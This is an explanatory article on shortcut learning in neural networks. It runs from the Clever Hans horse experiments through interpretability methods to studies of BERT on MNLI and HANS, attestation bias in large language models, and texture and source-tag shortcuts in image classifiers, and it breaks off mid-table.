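# Neural networks whose apparent abstraction rested on shortcuts

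## Abstraction, shortcuts and the methods for telling them apart

A neural network is a computer program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. A training procedure changes these settings, example by example, until the network's answers mostly match the right ones, so nobody writes its rules by hand. Researchers then usually judge the network by its score on test questions that were not used in training. A high score may mean that the network learned a general rule for the task, or only something narrower that happens to give the same answers on those questions. Researchers cannot tell which from the score alone. Psychologists ran into this problem with animals early in the twentieth century, most famously with a horse.

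Clever Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher in Berlin. In public exhibitions Hans tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof, and appeared to read, spell and keep track of the calendar. A commission examined him in September 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled tests, which he described in *Clever Hans* (1907). He alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. When the task was to tap the number on a card, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials if nobody did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the two men repeated the same sums knowing the totals, he got 29 right.

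To find the cue, Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only 2 of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Questioners leaned forward very slightly after asking, so as to watch the hoof, and jerked their heads up slightly when the right tap came. Hans began tapping at the lean and stopped at the jerk. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. The horse had learned to read small changes in posture and had not learned any arithmetic. Von Osten had not cheated, and had no idea that he was giving signals.

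### Shortcuts, heuristics, memorised patterns and abstractions

Neural networks can learn the same kind of rule that Hans did, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a "shortcut". A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the usual test data but fails when an accidental correlation in that data no longer holds. The paper demonstrates this with a simple network trained on pictures of stars and moons, in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network classified new pictures with the same layout almost perfectly but did no better than chance when the shapes were moved elsewhere, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

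Suppose that a network must pick the larger of two numbers, and that in every training pair both are whole numbers and one has more digits than the other. The network could learn to compare the values, or it could learn to pick whichever number has more characters.

| Pair | Larger value | More characters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 310 and 28 | 310 | 310 |
| 5 and 880 | 880 | 880 |
| 0.125 and 9 | 9 | 0.125 |
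| 3.1416 and 12 | 12 | 3.1416 |

The rules agree on the first three rows, and they would agree on ten million more pairs from the same source, because a whole number with more digits is always larger. They give different answers on the decimals in the last two rows. Researchers call such a change between training and test data a distribution shift. Not every distribution shift distinguishes the rules. A test on 40,312 and 977 also goes beyond the small numbers above, but both rules still pass it.

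Counting characters is not a mistake on the network's training data, because either rule fits that data equally well. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as the intended one depends on the observer. People expect a network to compare sizes or shapes because that is how they would solve the task themselves.

The same task serves for the other terms. A memorised pattern is a stored link between particular inputs and outputs that gives no answer for inputs outside the stored set: a network that had only stored the answer for 7 and 45 would have nothing to offer for 7 and 46. A heuristic is a narrow rule that responds to one pattern in the input and is right often, but not always or not everywhere, such as "favour a number that begins with 9". A bag of heuristics is a large collection of these, each adding a small amount to the score of some answer, with no single procedure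 organising them. An abstraction is an internal variable or procedure that captures what different inputs have in common and works in the same way for all of them. Here it might be an internal quantity that tracks the size of any number, whole or decimal, together with one comparison that every pair passes through. (Formal criteria for abstraction exist too, and ask for more than this.)

A rule can be both a shortcut and a heuristic, because "shortcut" describes how it fails and "heuristic" describes how little it covers. Some heuristics, however, rest on facts rather than accidental patterns. For example, two odd numbers always have an even sum, but a rule based on this only narrows down the answer, and only for some sums.

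### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and so are many of the small networks that researchers train for experiments. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or signs. Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, treats each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so "226 – 68 =" makes four tokens in four positions. At each position the network keeps a vector, that is, a long list of numbers, which begins as a code for the token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 in this model), and each layer adds something to it:

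new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

An attention head copies information from one position in the text to another. For each position, it assigns weights to the positions it may draw on and adds the weighted mixture of their contents. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that a few heads in Llama 3 8B copy information about the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where the model has to produce the answer.

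An MLP layer (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately and consists of neurons. A neuron computes one number from the vector at its position, its activation, and multiplies a fixed vector of its own by that number. The layer's output is the sum:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where a is a neuron's activation and v its fixed vector. The input therefore decides how much a neuron writes but never what it writes. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, perhaps in one neuron, perhaps across many. Some neurons respond to several concepts that look unrelated, so a feature need not have a neuron to itself.

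After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A standard formula makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to its logit, so a token whose logit is 2 points higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. Since heads and neurons all add to the same vector, researchers can estimate how much any one of them raised the logit of a token such as 158.

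### Behavioural tests

In a behavioural test, researchers change a network's input and examine only its answers. An informative test breaks a suspected correlation while keeping the rest of the task the same, as Pfungst did when he had the horse Clever Hans questioned by people who did not know the answers. If accuracy then collapses and nothing else has changed, the network relied on the correlation.

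That proviso is the main difficulty. A network that fails on 0.125 and 9 may have been counting characters, or the decimal point may have caused the error, since no training pair contained one. The pair 12.75 and 3 is a useful control because it also has a decimal point, but its longer number is the larger one. A network that gets this pair right and the other wrong was probably counting characters. Pfungst used the same kind of control. Hans wore the blinders in both conditions, so their discomfort could not explain his failures.

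Passing a test on shifted data shows less than failing it. A pass rules out one shortcut under one shift, but the network may still rely on others that the shift did not affect. If the test questions were in the training data, a pass may not rule out even that one shortcut, because the network could have answered from memorised patterns. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, that a single copy of a test in the training text can inflate the score.

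Another approach is to withhold the information that the task supposedly requires. If a model can answer questions about a film without seeing it, the questions contain a shortcut, but this doesn't show whether a different model that does see the film uses that shortcut. For such doubtful cases, Geirhos and colleagues adapt a maxim from animal psychology, recommending that researchers by default not credit a network with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would explain the result. This sensibly places the burden of proof on claims of high-level ability, but it doesn't establish that the simpler explanation is true of any particular network.

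### Tests inside the network

Two networks can give identical answers even though one computes them by a robust rule and the other by a shortcut, which is the main reason to examine a network's internals. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the methods for doing so into those that observe a network and those that intervene on it. The two kinds differ considerably in what they can prove.

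A **probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's internal activations. Nikankin and colleagues trained one probe for each layer and position of Llama 3 8B to pick the answer to a sum from 1,000 candidates. Accuracy was high only at the final position, from layer 16 onwards, which suggests that the answer takes shape there.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. Anyone standing beside Hans could have read the number on the card in front of him, but his tapping did not depend on it. Activations may likewise contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The probe may also have detected a different property that correlates with the one of interest. A powerful probe can even compute the property itself, and the review *Probing Classifiers*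 (2021) repeats a warning that complex probes may infer features that the network never uses.

As a safeguard, Barez and colleagues describe training the same kind of probe on random labels. If the probe scores 90% on the real property and 85% on the random labels, its success is only weak evidence that the network represents the property. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the network may encode it in a form too complicated for the probe to read.

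**Ablation** tests what depends on a component by setting its contribution to zero or to its average over many inputs. If performance drops, the behaviour depended on that component, at least for those inputs, but the drop does not show what the component computes. An unchanged score does not prove that the component was unused, because another part of the network may do the same job or take over when it is removed.

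The choice of replacement value also matters. Zero is arbitrary and can put a network into a state it never normally enters. An average keeps what is constant across the inputs and removes what varies, which is usually closer to what the experimenter wants. Removal can also be incomplete, as it was in Pfungst's experiments with Hans. His early blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether the horse had peered past them. Hans got 72% of those 39 right. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it seem that Hans didn't need to see anyone.

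**Activation patching** measures an internal activation's effect on the output by replacing it with the activation from another input. Nikankin and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on "21 + 17 =" and stored its activations. They then ran "226 – 68 =", replaced the activation of one attention head or one MLP layer with the stored one, and measured how far the probabilities moved from 158 towards 38. A large movement shows that the component carries information that differs between the two prompts and affects the answer, but not what that information is. The result also depends on the pair of prompts. If both had been subtractions, a component that carries only the operator would have shown no effect.

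Patching many components in turn yields a candidate circuit, a subset of the network's components that together carry out a task. The usual check is to ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the performance survives. Researchers call the surviving share faithfulness:

F = (C – B) / (M – B)

Here M is the full model's performance, C is the circuit's performance with the rest of the network ablated, and B is the baseline performance with everything ablated. If the full model scores 1.0, the circuit 0.84 and the baseline 0.2, then F = 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8. Subtracting B removes the 0.2 that the network scores even with everything ablated, which is not due to the circuit.

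Nikankin and colleagues report an average score of 0.96 for their arithmetic circuit. They measured performance by dividing the logit of the right answer by the largest logit, so the score is not a rate of correct answers and can be close to 1 even when the right answer comes a close second.

Faithfulness scores also depend on how the experimenter ablates the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure, and that seemingly minor changes in procedure changed the scores a lot. For example, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the same formula, but its circuit test leaves all attention heads and the first 16 layers intact, while its baseline ablates everything. Some of the resulting score must therefore come from parts of the model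 that the test never removed.

Faithfulness measures whether researchers have found the right components, so even a perfect score would not show whether a network has learned an abstraction. In the network that compares numbers by counting characters, a circuit containing only the character-counting components would reach a faithfulness of 1 on whole numbers of different lengths, because it reproduces everything the full network does on them. Researchers still have to work out what rule the components follow, and then test it on inputs like 0.125 and 9, where counting characters and comparing values give different answers.

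## Natural-language inference: BERT and word overlap

Researchers ran tests of this kind on networks for natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The network receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and assigns the pair one of three labels. "Entailment" means that if the premise is true, the hypothesis is true. "Contradiction" means that if the premise is true, the hypothesis is false. "Neutral" means that the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him", and "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The premise "I live in Carrollton" and the hypothesis "I have a house in Carrollton" are labelled neutral, because the speaker might rent a flat.

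Two large datasets dominated the field. SNLI has about 550,000 pairs and uses photo captions as premises. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs and takes its premises from ten kinds of written and spoken English. For both datasets, paid online workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis to fit each label.

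Many researchers took a high score on such data as a sign of understanding. Judging a pair of sentences may require handling word order, negation, quantities, word meanings or general knowledge, so a system that could judge any pair would need to handle all of these. Williams and colleagues therefore offered MNLI as a test of systems on nearly the full complexity of the language. In 2018 Google released BERT, a transformer it had trained on a large body of general text, largely by hiding words and having the network predict them. Researchers then fine-tuned BERT by continuing the training on MNLI's labelled pairs. It scored 84% on MNLI, compared with 92% for online workers and about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

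### Answers from the second sentence alone

It should be impossible to judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without reading the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a neural network that saw only the hypotheses on ten datasets. On six of them, it did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of those six, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system, which read the premises, had scored 80.6%.

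The clues came from the habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses. To write a contradiction, they often negated something, so "nobody", "never" and "nothing" became signs of that label. They tended to add a reason or purpose to neutral hypotheses, and in entailed ones they tended to replace a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The SNLI instructions may have encouraged this, since their example of an entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors". The word "cat" also indicated a contradiction, probably because many captions described dogs.

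Gururangan and colleagues tested whether networks that read both sentences also used this shortcut. They divided the test pairs into those their hypothesis-only classifier had got right and those it had got wrong. The best of three leading networks scored 88% on the first group of MNLI pairs and 64% on the second. This gap would be expected if the network relied on the clues, but a contradiction without any telltale word may also be harder for other reasons. The clues also cannot explain everything the network did, since 64% is still far above chance.

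Removing the clues afterwards is difficult. If researchers deleted every contradiction that contained "no", the word would remain mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and become a clue to those labels. Having language models write the hypotheses does not help either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis still do well on such data. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses also did much better on other language models' hypotheses than on human ones, so different models may produce similar clues.

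### Three heuristics and the HANS test

Another regularity involves both sentences. In SNLI, 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, but only 0.2% of the others do, perhaps because workers often produced an entailed sentence by deleting words. A network could therefore answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, and it would rarely be wrong. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks trained on MNLI had learned this rule or a narrower version of it. They described three heuristics:

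| Heuristic | Answers "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Example where it is right | Example where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up only of words from the premise | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | The artist and the student called the judge. → The student called the judge. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
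| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

The heuristics are nested, because a complete grammatical unit of the premise is also an unbroken run of its words, and such a run contains only words from the premise. In MNLI's training data, 2,158 pairs support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A network can get these right with a separate rule about negation and keep the heuristic for everything else.

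McCoy and colleagues then built a test of these heuristics called HANS. They wrote ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. Any of the nouns could plausibly do or undergo any of the actions, so a network could not reject a hypothesis for being absurd, like "The book read the student". Where a template depended on a particular use of a verb, they chose only verbs that appear in that use at least 50 times in MNLI's training data. HANS merges "contradiction" and "neutral" into one label, "non-entailment", so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

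BERT, which had scored 84% on MNLI, did as follows:

| Heuristic | Accuracy on entailed pairs | Accuracy on non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The six figures average about 55%, close to what guessing would give, because BERT answered "entailment" almost every time. It was wrong on every pair in which the subject and object swap places, such as the pair about the doctors and the lawyer in the table of heuristics. Three other networks, one of which had no access to word order, scored 11% or less on every group of non-entailed pairs.

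People also find HANS harder than MNLI. Online workers averaged 76% on it, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), whereas BERT's errors were almost all on non-entailed pairs. Difficulty alone would not produce that imbalance. BERT did not always follow the heuristics. For example, it correctly judged about half the time that a clause after "if" or "unless" need not be true.

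### Training data or capacity

BERT may have failed because it could not represent who did what to whom, or because training on MNLI rarely required that information. To separate these explanations, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the training data, enlarging it by about 8%. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, with no loss of accuracy on MNLI. It therefore had the capacity to represent this information, but the original data had not required it to. After the same extra training, the network without access to word order got only 26% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right, so a network's capacity still limits what it can learn from such data.

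A perfect score on familiar templates could, however, come from memorised patterns. The researchers therefore trained BERT again with some templates left out, and tested it on those:

| Template left out of training | Right answer | Accuracy after MNLI only | Accuracy after MNLI and other HANS templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly the lawyers advised the manager. → The lawyers advised the manager. | Entailment | 100% | 96% |
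| Probably the artists saw the authors. → The artists saw the authors. | Non-entailment | 8% | 84% |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. → The banker ran. | Entailment | 100% | 3% |
| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | Non-entailment | 50% | 100% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | Entailment | 100% | 0% |

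With "certainly" and "probably", BERT now distinguished two kinds of sentence that were absent from the extra training, as it would if it had learned a more general rule. With "because" and "unless", it reversed its earlier tendency and labelled nearly every such clause as not entailed. The failure on passive sentences probably has a similar cause. The training data still contained many non-entailed passives, and BERT seems to have learned that a passive premise means "non-entailment".

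The extra training also raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs in a separate set of comparisons with the pattern "A is not more nasty than B", from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. MNLI's lack of counterexamples thus explains much of the original failure, but adding them taught BERT some new shortcuts as well as some real distinctions.

### One hundred training runs

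Those results come from single copies of BERT. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times to see how much the outcome varied. Every run started from the same pretrained network and used the same data, so the runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the small classifier on top that produces the label.

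All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, which is held out from training. On the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs of HANS, they scored between 5% and 55%. On pairs with subject and object exchanged, they scored between 0% and 66%, with an average of 19%. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93% of the MNLI pairs, so even comparing their individual answers there would have revealed little of this difference. The earlier score of 0% on exchanged subjects and objects was therefore one of many possible outcomes, but no run came close to mastering the lexical overlap pairs.

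Such variation also makes it hard to judge attempts to remove the shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a method that searches a dataset for likely shortcuts and trains a network to depend on them less. With ordinary training, BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs. The method raised the second score to 54.3% and lowered the first by less than one point. But 54.3% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 19 points, and it is close to what guessing would give.

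Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for the source of the differences in the loss surface. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are, and training adjusts the network's settings, called weights, to lower it. If every possible combination of weights is a location in a landscape and the loss is its height, then training moves downhill. To find out whether two trained models A and B lie in the same valley, or basin, researchers can mix their weights:

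mixed weights = α × (weights of A) + (1 – α) × (weights of B)

They then raise α from 0 to 1 and measure the loss at each step. The models share a basin if the loss stays low throughout, but a ridge separates them if it rises along the way.

Juneja and colleagues applied this to the same 100 models. The models that did best on lexical overlap lay in one basin and those that did worst in another, with a ridge of higher loss between them. They measured the loss only on MNLI pairs, yet a model's position relative to the two basins predicted much of its accuracy on HANS. In a similar experiment with paraphrases, models near the centre of a basin moved further in as training continued, so longer training would probably not have changed their strategy.

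The two basins separate models with different heuristics, and the results do not support treating one basin as the shortcut and the other as the general rule. Models in the larger basin used grammatical structure and did better on the lexical overlap pairs, but they were more likely to follow the constituent heuristic. Models in the smaller basin treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words and did better on the constituent pairs.

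### Attention heads that both solutions share

A single network might also contain both a shortcut and a general solution, with training determining which prevails. Researchers have explained the behaviour of some small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks this way. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) tested whether this explanation also holds for BERT. If it does, the two solutions should use different components, and the network should need fewer components once the general solution prevails.

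They kept fine-tuning BERT on MNLI well after its MNLI accuracy levelled off. Only later did its accuracy on HANS begin to rise, reaching 87% on pairs with subject and object exchanged. They then searched for subnetworks, sets of attention heads and MLP layers that give nearly the same answers as the full model when the rest is ablated. Because the search is partly random, they repeated it 12 times.

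Subnetworks with half of the components removed scored within 3 points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on HANS varied widely. For clauses after "if", it ranged from 4% to 50%. With 70% removed, the subnetworks still scored about 75% on MNLI, but they almost always followed the heuristics on HANS.

Neither prediction held. Nine of BERT's 144 attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, whether or not it did well on HANS, although 12 random selections of the smaller size would almost never share even one head. The same nine were already in subnetworks taken from the model just before its HANS accuracy began to rise. As that accuracy rose, so did the number of components needed to reproduce it. Four of the nine heads link words that occur in both the premise and the hypothesis, which is the information the lexical overlap heuristic requires.

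If these heads belonged only to the shortcut, then ablating them should have left the model's performance on HANS unchanged or improved it. The opposite happened:

| Heads ablated | MNLI accuracy | Accuracy with subject and object exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| One head outside the nine (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% |
| One of the nine (head 0 in layer 4) | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| Three of the nine together | 80.4% | 3.6% |

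Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT first learns heads that compute simple features, and later adds other heads that build on their output. This fits the task, because a network must match each word with its counterpart in the other sentence before it can notice that a doctor and a president have changed roles. Matching repeated words is useful, and the shortcut is to answer "entailment" just because many words match. So researchers cannot fix the network by removing the heads that detect overlap, and finding such heads does not prove that a network relies on the shortcut.

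The full model was right on only 33% of the pairs with a clause after "if", so its general solution was far from complete. Ablating one of the nine heads raised that figure to 41%, which suggests not all of them help. A head's attention pattern is an imperfect guide to what the head computes. The researchers found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2, two other language models of that period, but warn that models with 7 billion or more weights may behave differently.

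### Shortcuts in larger language models

A large language model can judge whether one sentence follows from another after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no fine-tuning on MNLI. It therefore has less opportunity to learn the habits of the people who wrote that dataset, though it can learn other shortcuts from general text. HANS is a weaker test for such a model, because its sentences have been public since 2019 and may be in the model's training text.

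In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They first asked each model, without giving it a premise, whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown. They then changed the premise so that it no longer supported the hypothesis. For example, they replaced "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" with "George Bush resided in Texas" and kept the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas".

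The models were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailment" when they had already labelled the hypothesis true. McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias. They checked the altered premises by hand and found that about 10% did entail the hypothesis by accident, so not all of the "entailment" answers were errors.

The bias had a large effect on scores. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85 on unaltered pairs where the truth of the hypothesis indicated the right label, and 11 where it indicated the wrong one. LLaMA fell from 66 to 8 and PaLM from 79 to 32. The gaps shrank when the researchers replaced names with labels such as "location X", which suggests that the names had helped the models retrieve stored facts. The size of the effect varied by dataset, and PaLM lost less than 4 points on an older one, RTE-1.

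Attestation bias resembles the shortcut in the hypothesis-only experiments because both let a network answer without using the premise. But *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that attestation bias comes from pretraining, while the hypothesis-only shortcut comes from how people built the datasets. Better inference datasets would not prevent a model from learning attestation bias.

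Models can also rely on sentence structure instead of meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, or recurring sequences of parts of speech. If most training questions about countries have the same structure, a model may learn to associate that structure with answers about countries. In their opening example, a model correctly answered "France" to "Where is Paris located?", but gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with a similar structure.

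In a controlled test, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on facts about people, places, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact had its own template. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed 94% of the facts correctly in the wording it had trained on. It completed 93% when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, but only 40% when they used a template from another subject area. Its accuracy therefore depended heavily on structure and hardly at all on the meaning of the key words. But the model completed only 13% when random words filled the right template, so structure alone was seldom enough, and the Paris example is not typical.

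Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on E-SNLI, an inference dataset derived from SNLI. They counted a template as familiar for a given pair if the model had answered correctly with it, then reworded all the templates with synonyms. GPT-4o scored 44% with the familiar templates and 21% with the others, while Llama-4-Maverick scored 84% and 81%. This is weaker evidence than the controlled test because the unfamiliar templates were the ones with which the model had already failed, so any sensitivity to wording would produce a drop. Reliance on structure also does not easily explain why GPT-4o scored 89% when random words filled the familiar templates, twice its score with synonyms. The researchers could not confirm that either model had trained on this data, and they did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

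## Image classification: captions, textures and hospital markings

Like BERT, image classifiers can rely on shortcuts, and they may use cues that no person would think to use. An image classifier receives the colour values of every pixel and produces a score for each possible label, such as "horse" or "aeroplane". In the 2010s the standard classifier was a convolutional neural network (CNN), whose layers slide small filters across the image. Filters in the early layers respond to edges and spots of colour, and later layers combine those responses over progressively larger areas. Many researchers therefore assumed that the last layers recognised whole objects by their shape.

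### The horse classifier and the source tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs. One was a CNN first trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older system that is not a neural network. It describes small local patterns in eight overlapping areas of a picture and adds up weighted evidence from them. The two were about equally good at finding horses. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures of horses above other pictures, was 81.6% for the CNN and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

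To find out which pixels each classifier used, the researchers applied layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the output score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. It then repeats the division layer by layer until it reaches the pixels:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, and zᵢⱼ is the amount that neuron i in the layer below contributed to j's activation. Suppose the score for "horse" is 6 and came from two neurons, which contributed 2 and 1. They receive relevances of 4 and 2, and each passes its share on to its own inputs. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to the original score. Colouring each pixel by its relevance produces a heatmap. A variant of the method works for Fisher vector classifiers, though its heatmaps are coarser.

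The CNN's heatmaps for horse pictures highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag, a small line of text added by the website they came from. Researchers had used the dataset for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then erased the tag from a picture of a horse. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the CNN's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse. These edits are better evidence than the heatmaps because only the tag changed.

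Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, so the researchers also automated part of the search. They shrank every heatmap for a category to a grid of 20 by 20 values and linked each one to the heatmaps most similar to it. Groups with many links inside them and few links to the rest probably reflect different strategies, and a person then looks at examples from each group. For horses, the Fisher vector classifier had four groups:

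- the horse and its rider
- the source tag in upright pictures
- the source tag in wide pictures
- wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse-riding events

The tag was therefore only one of several cues. Four-fifths of the horse pictures lacked it, so the classifier could not have scored 80.5% from the tag alone. The hurdles are the same kind of shortcut, since a picture of a horse in a field has none.

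The search also found a shortcut in the CNN that the researchers had missed when they inspected its heatmaps by eye for all 20 categories. The CNN only took square pictures, so they had extended each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. Photographs of flying aeroplanes usually have plain sky at the edge, so this produced smooth blue bands at the top and bottom, which the CNN had learned to treat as evidence for "aeroplane". Filling the added area with random noise lowered the aeroplane score for pictures of aeroplanes, and filling it with sky blue tended to raise the score for pictures without them. The bands were a minor cue, and most of the relevance fell on the aeroplane.

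Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the CNN's better behaviour on horses partly to its earlier training on ImageNet, which has far more varied pictures in categories such as "zebra" and "sorrel", a type of horse. The network therefore probably had useful features for horses before it was trained on pictures with the tags. The older classifier learned only from the small dataset, and because it divided each picture into fixed areas, a cue that always appeared in the same corner was especially easy for it to learn.

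### Cue-conflict images

A classifier may also use a real property of the object that people would consider secondary. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether CNNs recognise objects by their shape or by their texture, meaning a surface pattern that repeats across an area, such as fur. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture indicate the same class, so a CNN could achieve high accuracy using either.

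The researchers separated them with style transfer, a technique that redraws one image with the surface patterns of another. It produced, for example, a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such pictures from 16 everyday categories, starting only from images that all four of their CNNs classified correctly. People saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then chose a category. The instructions said nothing about shape or texture. The researchers then counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

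| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages exclude answers that matched neither category, which were common because both people and networks found many of the pictures hard to recognise.

Changing the training data could change the result. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every picture in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for one trained on ordinary photographs. It also coped better with most kinds of distortion, such as added noise, but not with blurring. It had not trained on any of these distortions.

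The two versions of ResNet-50 also differed in how well they classified the kind of picture they had not been trained on. Top-5 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the correct label is among a network's five best guesses. The network trained on photographs scored 92.9% on new photographs and 16.4% on stylised pictures. The network trained on stylised pictures scored 79.0% on new stylised pictures and 82.6% on photographs, so what it had learned about shape worked on both kinds. A network trained on both kinds, and then again on photographs, slightly outperformed the ordinary ResNet-50 on photographs.

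### Classifying from small patches

These results raise the question of how much of ImageNet a network could classify without any knowledge of overall shape. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, answered it by building networks that cannot represent overall shape. Their BagNets are ResNet-50s altered so that each output of the last filter layer depends on a small square patch of the picture, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The whole picture is 224 pixels wide. The network calculates, for each patch separately, how strongly it supports each category, and then averages over all patches:

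score for a category = average over all patches of (evidence in that patch)

The position of a patch has no effect on a BagNet's score, so the network is close to a bag of heuristics. Five loose wheels would provide more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle, because nothing in the network checks for a frame between the wheels.

BagNets nevertheless did well on photographs. With 17-pixel patches they reached a top-5 accuracy of about 80%, the level of AlexNet, the CNN that had won the ImageNet competition in 2012. On the stylised pictures, however, Geirhos and colleagues found that they fell far behind an ordinary ResNet-50:

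| Network | Trained and tested on photographs | Trained and tested on stylised pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
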